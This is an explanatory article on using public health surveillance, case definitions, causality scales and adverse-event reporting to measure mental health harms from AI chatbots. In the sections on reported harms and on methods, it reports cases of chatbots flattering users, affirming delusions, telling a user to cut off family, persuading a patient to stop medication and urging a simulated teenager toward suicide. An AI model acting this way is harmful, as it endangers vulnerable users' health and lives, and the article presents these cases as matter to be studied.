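# Public Health Surveillance and Epidemiology for Harms from AI Chatbots

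## Chatbot harms and the public health approach

Public health surveillance is the ongoing collection and analysis of data on illness, injury and death in a population, so that authorities can act on it. Epidemiology, the science behind it, studies how often illness occurs in different groups, and why. Health agencies use both to follow epidemics and to monitor medicines for side effects once they are on sale. Since 2025, psychiatrists and epidemiologists have proposed using them to track harms from AI chatbots, which are computer systems that converse in natural language. General-purpose chatbots include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, act as a friend, partner or character.

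Some people have become delusional, dependent or suicidal while using chatbots heavily. Nobody knows how often this happens, or in how many cases the chatbot was a cause. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for finding out.

### The reported harms

Dependence is the most studied of these harms. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 articles on mental health harms from chatbots that use large language models (LLMs), the software that generates their replies. Of these, 36 dealt with emotional reliance on a chatbot or similar problematic use. Such use correlates with symptoms of mental illness, but a correlation cannot show which came first. Withdrawal from other people often comes up alongside dependence. The worry is that someone who bonds with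 a chatbot will see less of friends and family and become lonelier.

Suicide and self-harm are the gravest reported outcomes. *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Frances and Ramos, Psychiatric Times, 2025) describes a lawsuit in which a Florida mother blamed Character.AI for her teenage son's suicide. She filed it in October 2024 and the parties settled in January 2026 (Parikh and colleagues), so no court decided what part the chatbot played.

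Delusions are false beliefs held despite contrary evidence. People often call delusions that develop around chatbot use "AI psychosis", which is an informal label, not a diagnosis. Frances and Ramos retell one case from the *New York Times*, in which a man with no history of mental illness came to believe that he was living in a simulated world, as in the film *The Matrix*. The chatbot supported this belief and told him to minimize contact with friends and family, which he did. He grew suspicious only when it told him that he could bend reality and fly.

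The usual explanation is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its user and agree with claims that a friend would probably dispute. This mechanism is plausible but has little research behind it so far. Only seven of the 119 articles dealt mainly with delusions, and Diel and colleagues describe that literature as heavily conceptual.

Chatbots also give dangerous health advice. According to the Psychiatric Times report, ChatGPT persuaded a woman with severe mental illness that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop taking her medication.

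These accounts establish little more than that such events happen to people who use chatbots. Frances and Ramos call their own collection anecdotal, and it mixes real events with tests in which someone posed as a user. The lists of harms also mix different kinds of things. The typology of Diel and colleagues includes suicidal thinking, sycophancy and missing regulation, though they treat the last two as conditions that make harm possible. Participants in a Stanford University workshop, summarised in the Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety*, wanted researchers to separate harmful outcomes from the mechanisms and social settings behind them. A count of injured people has to start with the outcomes.

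### How many people use chatbots, and for what

OpenAI says that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February 2026, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that DoNews published in December, relaying a Bloomberg story. In the United States, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) in June that they use chatbots, while in August 2024 only 33% had ever tried one. Most people use them in moderation. About a quarter of adults use one daily and 4%, or roughly ten million people, almost constantly, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

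In February 2026, 20% of US adults used chatbots for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to a chart in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. These estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. When *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) asked about eight specific health purposes, such as working out the cause of symptoms or understanding lab results, 34% of adults reported using chatbots for at least one.

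Young people are a separate concern. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. An estimated 19.2%, or about 8 million people, had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A year earlier, with slightly different wording, the figure was 13.1%. Of those who had sought such advice, 63.3% had told nobody, so a system that relies on relatives or doctors to notice a problem could miss them.

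Estimates elsewhere are scattered. The policy brief *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* puts mental health use at about 37% of adults in the United Kingdom and 28% of a community sample in Australia.

 

*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two widely quoted figures. One AI developer found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of a week's messages, while the advocacy group Common Sense Media reported that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions. Both figures can be right because the developer measured apparent emergencies as a share of messages, and Common Sense Media counted teenagers who had ever used a chatbot in a broadly social way.

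### What public health adds

A psychiatrist treating a delusional patient wants to know what will help that patient, while a tester wants to know what a chatbot will output. In one test in the Psychiatric Times report, a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy in conversations with ten popular chatbots, and several urged him to kill himself. This result is alarming, but it does not show how many real 14-year-olds receive such replies or what happens to them afterwards.

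Public health practitioners study populations by counting events, comparing groups, and looking for what explains the differences, then try to change the conditions that cause harm. In 1854, the London physician John Snow compared cholera deaths in households supplied by two water companies and found far more where the water came from a sewage-polluted stretch of the Thames, a pattern he could not have found by examining individual patients. For chatbots, the conditions to change might be a model's tendency to agree with users or the shortage of affordable therapy that leads people to use chatbots.

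*Exposure* is contact with the suspected cause, such as using a companion chatbot for an hour a night. The *denominator* is the number of people, or the amount of use, that cases are counted against. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by a third between February and December 2026, so a one-third rise in reports of delusions over that period would be consistent with no change in risk. *Prevalence* is the share of people who have a condition at a given time, such as the percentage of Replika users who are emotionally dependent on it today. *Incidence* is the rate at which new cases appear, such as the number of users per 100,000 who become delusional for the first time in a year.

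The *background rate* is how often the harm would occur in the same people without the exposure. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 people (an invented figure) developed a first psychosis each year whether or not they used chatbots. A service with 1.2 billion users would then have 240,000 such cases among its users each year, even if it caused none of them. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, showed signs of severe mental distress. Diel and colleagues point out that this estimate comes from internal classifiers that no outsider has verified. Even a perfect classifier would not measure how many of those people would have been in the same state without ChatGPT.

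*Confounding* is a misleading association that arises when something affects both exposure and outcome. Severe distress sends people to chatbots and also raises the risk of suicide, so users could have more suicides than non-users even if chatbots were harmless. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported survey data linking distress to chatbot use. Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI seek mental health help from it, but almost half of those in severe distress do. *Reverse causation* means that the illness leads to the chatbot use. For example, a man in the first weeks of a psychotic episode might stay up all night discussing his beliefs with a chatbot, and his family might later conclude that the illness began with the chats.

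Confounding can also hide a harm. Parikh and colleagues analysed a survey in which 73% of US adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree. Better-educated people tend to be healthier, so an unadjusted comparison of users and non-users could make chatbots look safer than they are.

### From calls for monitoring to a framework

In Psychiatric Times in August 2025, Frances and Ramos proposed safety checks for chatbots modelled on those for medicines. In the United States, a new drug goes through trials before sale and safety monitoring afterwards. They called for stress tests before a chatbot's release, then "continuous surveillance, monitoring, and public reporting of all adverse effects", under an agency with power to enforce standards. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* later asked for a public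 register where clinicians, consumers and relatives could report adverse events, as they can for drugs. There is also disagreement about which authority should run such a system.

A register of chatbot harms requires agreement on which harms to record. At a January 2026 panel discussion, recounted in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, the psychiatrist John Torous said that researchers had neither a list of AI-inflicted harms nor methods to measure them. He also worried that the field was concentrating on deaths by suicide and neglecting less severe harms that still matter.

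Some AI researchers have borrowed the language of epidemiology for other purposes. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) looks for population-wide patterns of error in AI outputs, not at users' health. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) distinguishes a steady background level of reported AI incidents from a surge, as epidemiologists do with disease. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) is more relevant here because it estimates trends in harm and exposure separately and tries the method on conversational AI and self-harm. Its weakness is that it relies on databases built from news stories, which over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English, so a user who slowly stops seeing friends will hardly ever appear in them.

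Parikh and colleagues, from Yale and three other universities, argue that AI has become a determinant of health, meaning one of the biological, environmental, behavioural and social conditions that shape how healthy people are. Other researchers had already added digital conditions, such as broadband access, to that list. Parikh and colleagues say AI differs from broadband because it generates new content and adapts to each person in real time. It also affects information, behaviour and relationships at once, and it changes whenever a company updates the model.

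"Public Health Surveillance and Epidemiology for Harms from AI Chatbots" criticizes most existing experiments for giving people one short task and measuring the effect soon afterwards, which it compares to studying diet from a single meal in a laboratory. Company usage data cover only users, which is like studying smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone. The paper also states that no nationally representative survey links AI use to health outcomes.

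The framework borrows a distinction from air pollution research between ambient exposure, the pollution in a city's air, and personal exposure, the pollution one resident breathes in. For AI, ambient exposure comes from algorithms that rank search results, curate news feeds or help decide insurance claims, and it reaches even people who have never used a chatbot. Personal exposure is direct, voluntary use, such as asking a chatbot for advice or comfort. Researchers can study ambient exposure by comparing whole populations before and after a policy change, but they need to follow individuals over time to study personal exposure.

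Nearly all the harms in the case reports involve personal exposure, but ambient exposure still matters because it complicates the comparison group. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten US adults read AI summaries in search results, although about half never use chatbots, so a study's "unexposed" group will include many people with some contact with AI. The framework is less convincing when it proposes regulation as the remedy for ambient exposure, and behaviour and education as the remedy for personal exposure. A companion chatbot's design also shapes personal use, and regulators can set rules for that design. Parikh and colleagues partly concede this when they compare AI use to drinking, which depends on taxes as well as personal taste.

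One possible study would test whether sustained chatbot use leads to depression in adolescents. Researchers would recruit 13- to 17-year-olds with no previous diagnosis, record their chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and phone logs, and count new depressive episodes. They would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships. The study would be difficult because teenagers prone to depression may seek out chatbots, and the hours spent chatting may replace sleep, sport or other time online. The chatbot itself may also change between measurements. Because its replies adapt to each user, two teenagers who use the same product every day do not receive the same exposure.

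None of this has yet produced an estimate of harm. The framework is also very broad, covering hospital triage software as well as Replika. It includes a warning that comparing AI to pollution may pathologize ordinary use. Less soot is always better, but moderate chatbot use might help someone whom extreme use would hurt. A surveillance system that treated every conversation as a toxic exposure would therefore miscalculate the harm.

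### Benefits that belong in the count

Access is the most concrete benefit. Among Americans who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, 14% said they could not pay for a doctor's visit, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* notes that people in the United Kingdom often use chatbots while they wait a long time for care. A fair comparison has to include the possibility that, for these people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no help at all.

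There is also some evidence of clinical benefit. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* cites preliminary randomized trials in which generative AI therapy chatbots reduced symptoms. However, most people in distress who talk to chatbots use ones that were not built for therapy.

In the survey of 12- to 21-year-olds by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot found it somewhat or very helpful, though the researchers caution that flattery may partly explain this. Kikuchi and colleagues report a more negative view among US adults, 39% of whom think chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think the reverse. But many of those respondents never use a chatbot, and an opinion poll cannot establish how chatbots affect health.

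Chatbots' effect on loneliness is the hardest to classify as a benefit or a harm. The National Academy of Medicine account notes that a simulated relationship can help people who are lonely or marginalised, but can also replace human relationships. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* links sustained use with loneliness and reduced socialising. Both effects could occur in the same person. If she feels better after an evening's conversation but has fewer friends a year later, a survey taken that evening would record only the benefit.

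## Deciding what counts as a case

Epidemiologists use a case definition, a standard set of criteria, to decide whether someone has the condition in question. For chatbot harms, the definition would determine whether a woman who has fewer friends after a year of chatbot use counts as a case. CDC's *Lesson 1*, from a training course by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, explains that when every health department uses the same definition, a difference between two cities or two years is probably real rather than a result of labelling cases differently.

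AI psychosis has no agreed definition, and one published definition is very broad. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), which tests how readily language models reinforce delusions, applies the term to any "onset or exacerbation of adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use of generative AI. Nielsen and Osler object in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) that this could include someone with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse. Such a person is not psychotic and often knows that the worry is part of an illness.

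### Loose and strict definitions

A loose definition catches most true cases but also includes people who have something else. For rubella, a suspected case is anyone with a sudden, generalized rash, so the definition also includes people with measles, chickenpox and drug allergies. Health officials accept these false cases when missing a real one would be dangerous. A strict definition excludes most false cases but misses some real ones. Investigators tracing a *Salmonella* outbreak may count only patients with a positive laboratory test, so they miss sick people who were never tested.

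Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 100,000 users develop psychosis in a year (the figures are invented). A loose definition, such as "strange beliefs that worry a relative", might catch 48 of them, but also 1% of the other users, or about 1,000 people who are not psychotic. A strict definition that requires a psychiatrist's diagnosis might catch only 30 of them, plus ten people who are not psychotic. The strict count of 40 is too low, but the loose count of about 1,050 is about 20 times the true number. When a harm is rare, even a small error rate among people without it can produce far more false cases than real ones.

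For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched patient records in Tennessee and found 28 people whose chatbot use, in the raters' judgement, had made psychosis worse. They put another 28 people, who had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use, in a separate category. A looser case definition covering both groups would have doubled the total.

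Investigators often start with a loose case definition to see how far a problem extends, then tighten it when they test causes, because counting people who don't have the condition can mislead them. CDC's *Lesson 6* notes that the definitions for AIDS and SARS instead started narrow and were loosened later. Both diseases were new, and a narrow first definition helped doctors learn what a typical case looked like. Psychosis linked to chatbots is similar, since nobody yet knows whether it has typical features. That is a reason to start with a narrow definition of psychosis and to record dependence and other harms under separate definitions.

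### Grading the evidence for an illness

Investigators can also use several thresholds at once. In an outbreak, a confirmed case usually has a positive laboratory test, a probable case has the typical symptoms without laboratory confirmation, and a possible case has fewer of those symptoms.

Vaccine-safety researchers use similar levels of certainty from the Brighton Collaboration, an international group that writes case definitions for events after vaccination. In *Disentangling a Thorny Issue*, a study of heart inflammation (myocarditis) after COVID-19 vaccination, a definitive case needs either inflamed heart tissue under the microscope, or both raised heart markers in the blood and an abnormal scan. A probable case needs symptoms and an abnormal test result. Under the Brighton rules in *Neonatal seizures*, an assessor starts at the lowest level and moves up only as far as the evidence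 allows. Reports with too little information go into a separate category, which keeps them on record without counting them as cases.

Psychosis can be defined as a case without a laboratory test. Doctors already do this for Kawasaki syndrome, a childhood illness that also has no such test, by requiring at least five days of fever, four of five physical signs and the lack of a better explanation. For psychosis, a confirmed case might require a psychiatrist's examination, a probable case might require clinical notes that describe delusions, and a possible case might require a relative's account.

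These grades rate the certainty of the illness, not of its cause. A patient with definitive myocarditis after a vaccination certainly has myocarditis, but the vaccine may not have caused it. For the same reason, CDC warns investigators not to include the suspected exposure in the case definition. If they suspect that something in the west wing of a factory is making people ill, they should count illness throughout the factory and then compare the wings. The term "AI psychosis" goes against this advice because it includes the suspected exposure. If only chatbot users can be cases, investigators cannot compare their risk with that of other people.

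Health agencies sometimes break the rule on purpose. In 2019, US investigators defined a vaping-related lung injury partly by e-cigarette use in the 90 days before symptoms, but also required a scan showing lung damage and no other plausible diagnosis. *Characteristics of a Multistate Outbreak of Lung Injury Associated with E-cigarette Use* reported 805 cases by late September and described what the patients had vaped. The approach would work badly for chatbots because about half of US adults use them. A definition based on chatbot use in the 90 days before symptoms could include about half of all new psychosis patients even if chatbots had no effect.

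### Judging the cause of a single case

Once investigators know that an illness is real, they can ask whether a product caused it. In pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they reach the market, assessors judge this case by case. They look at timing, other possible causes, *dechallenge* (whether symptoms fade when the exposure stops) and *rechallenge* (whether symptoms return when the exposure resumes).

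One common method comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC) in Sweden. Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024), in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, set out its six categories:

- **Certain:** the timing fits, no disease or other drug explains the event, it responds plausibly to withdrawal, and it is a specific, recognizable medical event. Rechallenge supports the link, if it is necessary.
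- **Probable:** the timing is reasonable, other causes are unlikely and the response to withdrawal makes clinical sense. Rechallenge is not necessary.
- **Possible:** the timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event. Information on withdrawal may be missing.
- **Unlikely:** the timing makes a link improbable and other explanations are plausible.
- **Conditional:** the assessor is waiting for more data.
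- **Unassessable:** the information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement it.

The Naranjo scale, which researchers in Toronto published in 1981, replaces this overall judgement with ten questions worth between −1 and +2 points each. According to LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs, a total of 9 or more means the drug was a definite cause, 5 to 8 a probable cause, 1 to 4 a possible cause, and 0 or less a doubtful cause.

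Daniel is an invented 24-year-old chatbot user. His mother has schizophrenia, and he has slept badly for years. In January he starts talking to a chatbot every night, and by April he sleeps about four hours. In May he tells his sister that the chatbot is conscious and has chosen him to reveal a hidden law of physics. In June he is admitted to hospital, where he has no phone and takes antipsychotic medication, and the belief fades within a month. In September he stops the medication and goes back to the chatbot, and three weeks later the belief returns.

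A cautious assessor might score his first episode like this:

| Naranjo question | Answer for Daniel | Points | What a chat log could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports? | No, published cases leave the cause open | 0 | Nothing |
| 2. Did the event follow the exposure? | Yes, as far as anyone knows | +2 | Date of first use and first mention of the belief |
| 3. Did it improve when exposure stopped? | Unclear, because he also took medication | 0 | Date he stopped |
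| 4. Did it return with re-exposure? | Unclear, because he had also stopped medication | 0 | Date he resumed, and what he wrote next |
| 5. Could another cause alone explain it? | Yes | −1 | Hours he was awake at night |
| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | Nobody tested this | 0 | Nothing |
| 7. Was there a toxic level in the blood? | No equivalent | 0 | Amount of use, but no known toxic level |
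| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose? | Yes, he got worse as his hours rose | +1 | Hours and messages per night |
| 9. Did he react this way to an earlier exposure? | No | 0 | Any earlier conversations |
| 10. Is there objective evidence of the event? | Yes, a psychiatrist observed it | +1 | His own words at the time |

The total is 3, which rates as "possible". Daniel's case would also be "possible" under WHO-UMC, because schizophrenia could explain the episode. A less cautious assessor could give points for the published reports, the recovery and the relapse, and reach 7, or "probable", from the same facts.

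Timing is harder to establish than it looks, because a log records when Daniel first typed a belief, which may be weeks after he first held it. If he was already delusional in January, question 2 scores −1 and his total falls to zero.

Other causes are harder to settle. Under LiverTox's instructions, a risk factor is not an alternative cause, so his mother's schizophrenia does not take away a point by itself. A first episode of schizophrenia that would have come anyway does count as one, and it might look the same as harm from the chatbot. His lack of sleep is part of how the chatbot harmed him if the chats kept him awake, but it is an alternative cause if he chatted because he could not sleep.

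Dechallenge works best when stopping the exposure is the only change. *Isolated high altitude psychosis, delirium at high altitude* describes climbers who, according to media reports, recovered once they descended, and it found no reports that they had needed antipsychotics. Daniel lost access to his chatbot and started a drug at about the same time. If he had stayed delusional, that would not have ruled out the chatbot as a cause either, because a delusion can outlast whatever started it.

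A doctor cannot ethically send a recovering patient back to a chatbot to see whether psychosis returns, but some patients go back on their own. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarizes the case of a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she was communicating with a dead relative. Her symptoms returned when she kept using AI after stopping her medication. She had also been taking stimulants and losing sleep, so the relapse has at least three possible explanations besides the chatbot. The instructions for the Naranjo scale also require a similar dose on re-exposure, which is hard to guarantee if the company has since updated the model.

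Daniel's point on Question 8 may be unwarranted, because his delusion may have increased his hours and the scale has no deduction for reverse causation.

The ten questions don't use the log's greatest advantage, which is that it shows what the chatbot wrote before and after each of Daniel's claims. A pharmacy record shows only that a patient received a drug. With the log, an assessor could see whether Daniel brought up the hidden law himself and the chatbot praised it, or whether the chatbot suggested it. The log would not show cannabis use, conversations on another app or beliefs he kept to himself. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) propose that psychiatrists fill some of these gaps by taking a "technological history", which would cover which systems a patient uses, whether use cuts into sleep, how attached the patient has become and what happens when the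 patient takes a break from them.

Even with a perfect log and interview, a first episode without rechallenge could score at most 8, one point short of "definite". Ratings also vary with the assessor and the method. Three of the scale's authors agreed fairly well on 63 cases, but when two reviewers applied it to 225 suspected liver injuries, they agreed on only 45% (LiverTox). In *A multi-center cross-sectional study of Chinese Herbal Medicine-Drug adverse reactions*, a committee judged 12 of 18 cases "unlikely" on the WHO scale but only six "doubtful" on the Naranjo scale. A single answer can also change a case's category. *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* reports a psychosis that scored 4, "possible", because other drugs might have caused it. Ruling them out would have raised the score to 7, "probable". Both methods help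 show how an assessor reached a verdict, but a Naranjo score of 7 does not mean a 70% chance that the product caused the harm.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

One argument for recognizing a distinct condition is that the reported patients differ from others with psychosis. Au Yeung and colleagues describe people who have delusions but rarely hallucinate, and whose speech is not notably disordered. They withdraw from friends but remain intensely sociable with the chatbot. Some willingly let it make their decisions, whereas people with classic delusions of control feel that an outside force is intruding on them. People have long had delusions about radios and satellites, but a chatbot can discuss the delusion with them and add to it. A separate diagnosis might also prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, much as recognizing gaming disorder drew attention to problem gaming.

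Au Yeung and colleagues also give the arguments against, and they say they drew their list of features from media stories, case reports and their own clinical ideas. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, use some of the same material but see a closer resemblance to schizophrenia, including possible loss of motivation. It is too early to define a new disease if reviewers cannot agree on the typical patient's features.

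Nielsen and Osler think that most of this is "old wine in new bottles". They distinguish the form of an experience from its content. Remembering, imagining and hallucinating a white mouse are different forms of experience with the same content. People with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may all believe that their neighbours are spying on them, but they may need different treatment. Grouping patients because their delusions feature AI could therefore hide the illness that a doctor needs to treat. The Tennessee records give this view some support, because Bergson and colleagues classed many more chatbots as amplifiers of existing symptoms than as catalysts of new ones.

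But similar symptoms can have different causes. Paranoia caused by amphetamines can look like schizophrenia, yet doctors diagnose it separately. Nielsen and Osler accept that the relationship with a chatbot may involve something new. They suggest that long use could draw people into a private world that still feels shared, even if they never become psychotic. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, take a middle position, using "AI psychosis" only as a descriptive label and treating chatbots as one influence on how a psychosis begins or develops.

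A third proposal would also count people who suffer badly without becoming psychotic. *Digital Adverse Events* defines such an event as an unintended negative outcome, from delusions to dependence and social withdrawal, that is associated in time with the use of a digital system. It would classify each event by type, presumed mechanism, severity, the user's vulnerability and the system's features. The paper calls monitoring these events "digital psychopathovigilance". Its best argument is that doctors can record a harm before anyone has proved the cause, as they already do with medicines.

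The category is too broad to serve as a case definition. It could include both a suicide attempt and a bad mood after an argument with a chatbot, and a total combining them would mean very little. It would work better as a heading for reports, with a separate definition for each harm under it.

Researchers can start counting cases before the dispute is settled if they define psychosis by existing criteria, whatever the patient's delusions are about, and record chatbot use separately. Tong and colleagues list four things that a reported case might be: a psychotic illness in which AI is only the theme of the delusions, a psychosis triggered by AI-related stress, a strongly held idea that falls short of psychosis, or a mood disorder with AI-themed delusions. Researchers cannot use existing reports to tell these apart. They could at least try if records kept the diagnosis, the theme of the patient's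 beliefs and chatbot use in separate fields.

### Harms without a date of onset

Dependence and isolation develop gradually, unlike Daniel's admission to hospital, which has a date. Naranjo's second question, whether the event followed the exposure, has no clear answer if nobody can say when the event began. Manjhi and colleagues note that delayed and chronic reactions are hard to assess even with medicines.

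The simplest solution is to measure prevalence, which needs no date of onset. Abesadze and colleagues summarize a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students in which 8.3% reported heavy dependence on chatbots, defined as a score of 8 to 10.

To measure new cases, researchers have to assess the same people repeatedly and agree on what counts as the start. *Psychosis in Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a study of patients with an autoimmune disease, reviewed them every year and took the first episode as the date of onset. It counted repeated episodes within one review period as a single event, and recorded a new event only after the previous one had resolved. For chatbot dependence, researchers could by convention date the start from the first of two consecutive assessments at which someone had tried and failed to cut down and was neglecting work, sleep or relationships.

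A definition of dependence also has to require harm, because one based only on hours of use would include a translator who works with a chatbot all day. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder requires loss of control and significant impairment, normally over at least 12 months. A similar time requirement for chatbots would exclude short periods of heavy use, but it would also delay finding real cases.

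Isolation is harder to define because people differ in how much company they want. A fixed threshold, such as seeing friends less than once a month, would include people who are content with little company and miss someone who used to see friends five evenings a week and now sees them once. A better definition would be a lasting, unwelcome drop from the person's own earlier level of social contact. Applying it requires a measurement from before the heavy use began, which doesn't exist for many current users.

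## Collecting reports of harm

Once investigators have a case definition, the cheapest way to find cases is to let people report them. A *spontaneous report* is an account of a suspected harm that a patient, relative or clinician sends in voluntarily. Regulators have used these reports to monitor medicines since the 1960s, and *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* proposes a register of chatbot harms that would work the same way.

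### From a report to a warning

The United Kingdom set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the scheme. Health professionals and patients report voluntarily, while drug companies must report by law, according to MHRA's *Overview of Signal Detection and Disproportionality*. Patients could not report until 2005. By 2022, patients and other members of the public were sending 23% of reports, excluding those on COVID-19 vaccines, according to the Patient Safety Commissioner's *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated*.

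Suppose a man starts a new antidepressant and has suicidal thoughts a week later. He or his doctor fills in a form with the drug, the reaction and the dates. They only need to suspect that the drug was responsible, not prove it.

Staff then code the report by matching the reporter's words to a standard list of terms, so that a computer can count similar reports together. This loses some detail. For example, New Zealand's national database had no term for the "brain zaps" that some patients blamed on an antidepressant, so MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie counted "electrical shock sensations" instead in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (2020). A chatbot database would need terms that drug databases probably lack, such as one for believing that a chatbot is conscious.

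The next step is to look for *signals*, meaning information that suggests a possible new link between a product and a harm but still needs testing. According to MHRA's *Guidance on adverse drug reactions*, software scores each drug-reaction pair every week by how unusually often people report it. Filtering by score removes about 85% of the pairs. Staff also look at some reports regardless of score, including deaths, reactions in children and anything about a new medicine under additional monitoring.

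Scientists, doctors and pharmacists then judge whether the drug is likely to be the cause. They consult other evidence, such as epidemiological studies and data from foreign regulators, and weigh the harm against the drug's benefits. If they are convinced, the agency can add the reaction to the drug's list of side effects, restrict who may take it or require a prescription. In rare cases it takes the drug off the market.

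The US system is much larger. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to process about six million reports a year in seven databases, including the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) for drugs. In March 2026 it began merging them into a single database that publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

Some suspicions turn out to be wrong. Several weight-loss drugs, including Wegovy, carried a warning about suicidal thoughts, and the FDA had also been evaluating reports of such thoughts in people who took drugs of this type. In January it asked manufacturers to remove the warning (FDA, 2026). Its review of 91 trials found that the 60,338 people taking the drugs had no higher risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour than the 47,572 on placebo (The Washington Times, 2026). A study of more than 2.2 million people starting either one of these drugs or a different diabetes medicine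 found no increase in self-harm, according to The Medical Letter. The FDA could settle the question because it had placebo groups and prescription records, but researchers have very little comparable data for checking worrying reports about chatbots.

### The proportional reporting ratio

A database of reports does not include the people who used a product without trouble, so it cannot give a rate of harm. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares reports with other reports instead. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed the method on Yellow Card data. The formula is:

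PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports of the harm for the product in question, and *b* is the number of reports of anything else for that product. The letters *c* and *d* are the same two counts for all other products. An invented database of 1,000 chatbot reports might look like this:

| | Delusion reports | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 (*a*) | 170 (*b*) | 200 |
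| All other chatbots | 40 (*c*) | 760 (*d*) | 800 |

Delusions make up 15% of the reports about Chatbot A (30 of 200) and 5% of the reports about the others (40 of 800), so the PRR is 15/5, or 3.0. Analysts commonly call a result a signal if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared value is at least 4, which chance alone would rarely produce. The delusion reports about Chatbot A easily meet these thresholds, with a chi-squared value of about 25. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* used the same thresholds, along with a correction for running many tests at once.

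A PRR of 3.0 does not mean that Chatbot A's users are three times as likely to become delusional. If Chatbot A had 100 million users and the other chatbots had 50 million combined, its users would have sent 0.3 delusion reports per million users, compared with 0.8 per million for the others. The PRR would still be 3.0.

The ratio also depends on reports unrelated to delusions. If another 200 people complained that Chatbot A had given them bad legal advice, delusions would make up only 30 of its 400 reports. The PRR would drop to 1.5 and the signal would disappear, even though the number of delusion reports had not changed.

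A harder problem is choosing what to compare chatbots with. If they were compared with each other, and all caused delusions equally often and attracted similar complaints otherwise, each would have a PRR of about 1 and the method would detect nothing. Comparing them with medicines would make them stand out for almost any psychiatric symptom, partly because reports about medicines also cover physical effects, such as rashes, that nobody reports for chatbots.

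Instead of the PRR, the MHRA now compares the number of reports linking a product to a harm with the number it would expect if the two were unrelated. Chatbot A accounts for 20% of the 1,000 reports and delusions for 7%, so the expected number is 14. The actual number is 30, about 2.1 times as many. A statistical adjustment then moves this ratio towards 1 if the expected number is small, because a few chance reports could otherwise make it extreme.

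This newer method works badly when one product dominates the database. In the Human Line Project's collection, the best-studied set of chatbot reports, about 68% of the accounts involve ChatGPT. Even if every delusion report in such a database concerned ChatGPT, its ratio could not exceed 1/0.68, or about 1.5. The usual UK threshold for a signal is 2.5, so ChatGPT could never reach it. Comparing one version of ChatGPT with another would avoid this problem, but only if reporters recorded the version.

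Most signals don't reveal a new harm, even for medicines. Of the 481 signals that Evans and colleagues found in reports from 1996 to 1998, 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, 13% were probably symptoms of the illness the drug was treating, and 17% needed further evaluation. The share due to existing illness could well be higher for chatbots, since many people start confiding in one because they are already distressed.

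Researchers often forget these limits. According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a check of 100 published disproportionality studies found that many overstated the evidence for a causal link. If a regulator published PRRs for named chatbots, journalists would probably misread them as a safety ranking.

### What publicity does to the numbers

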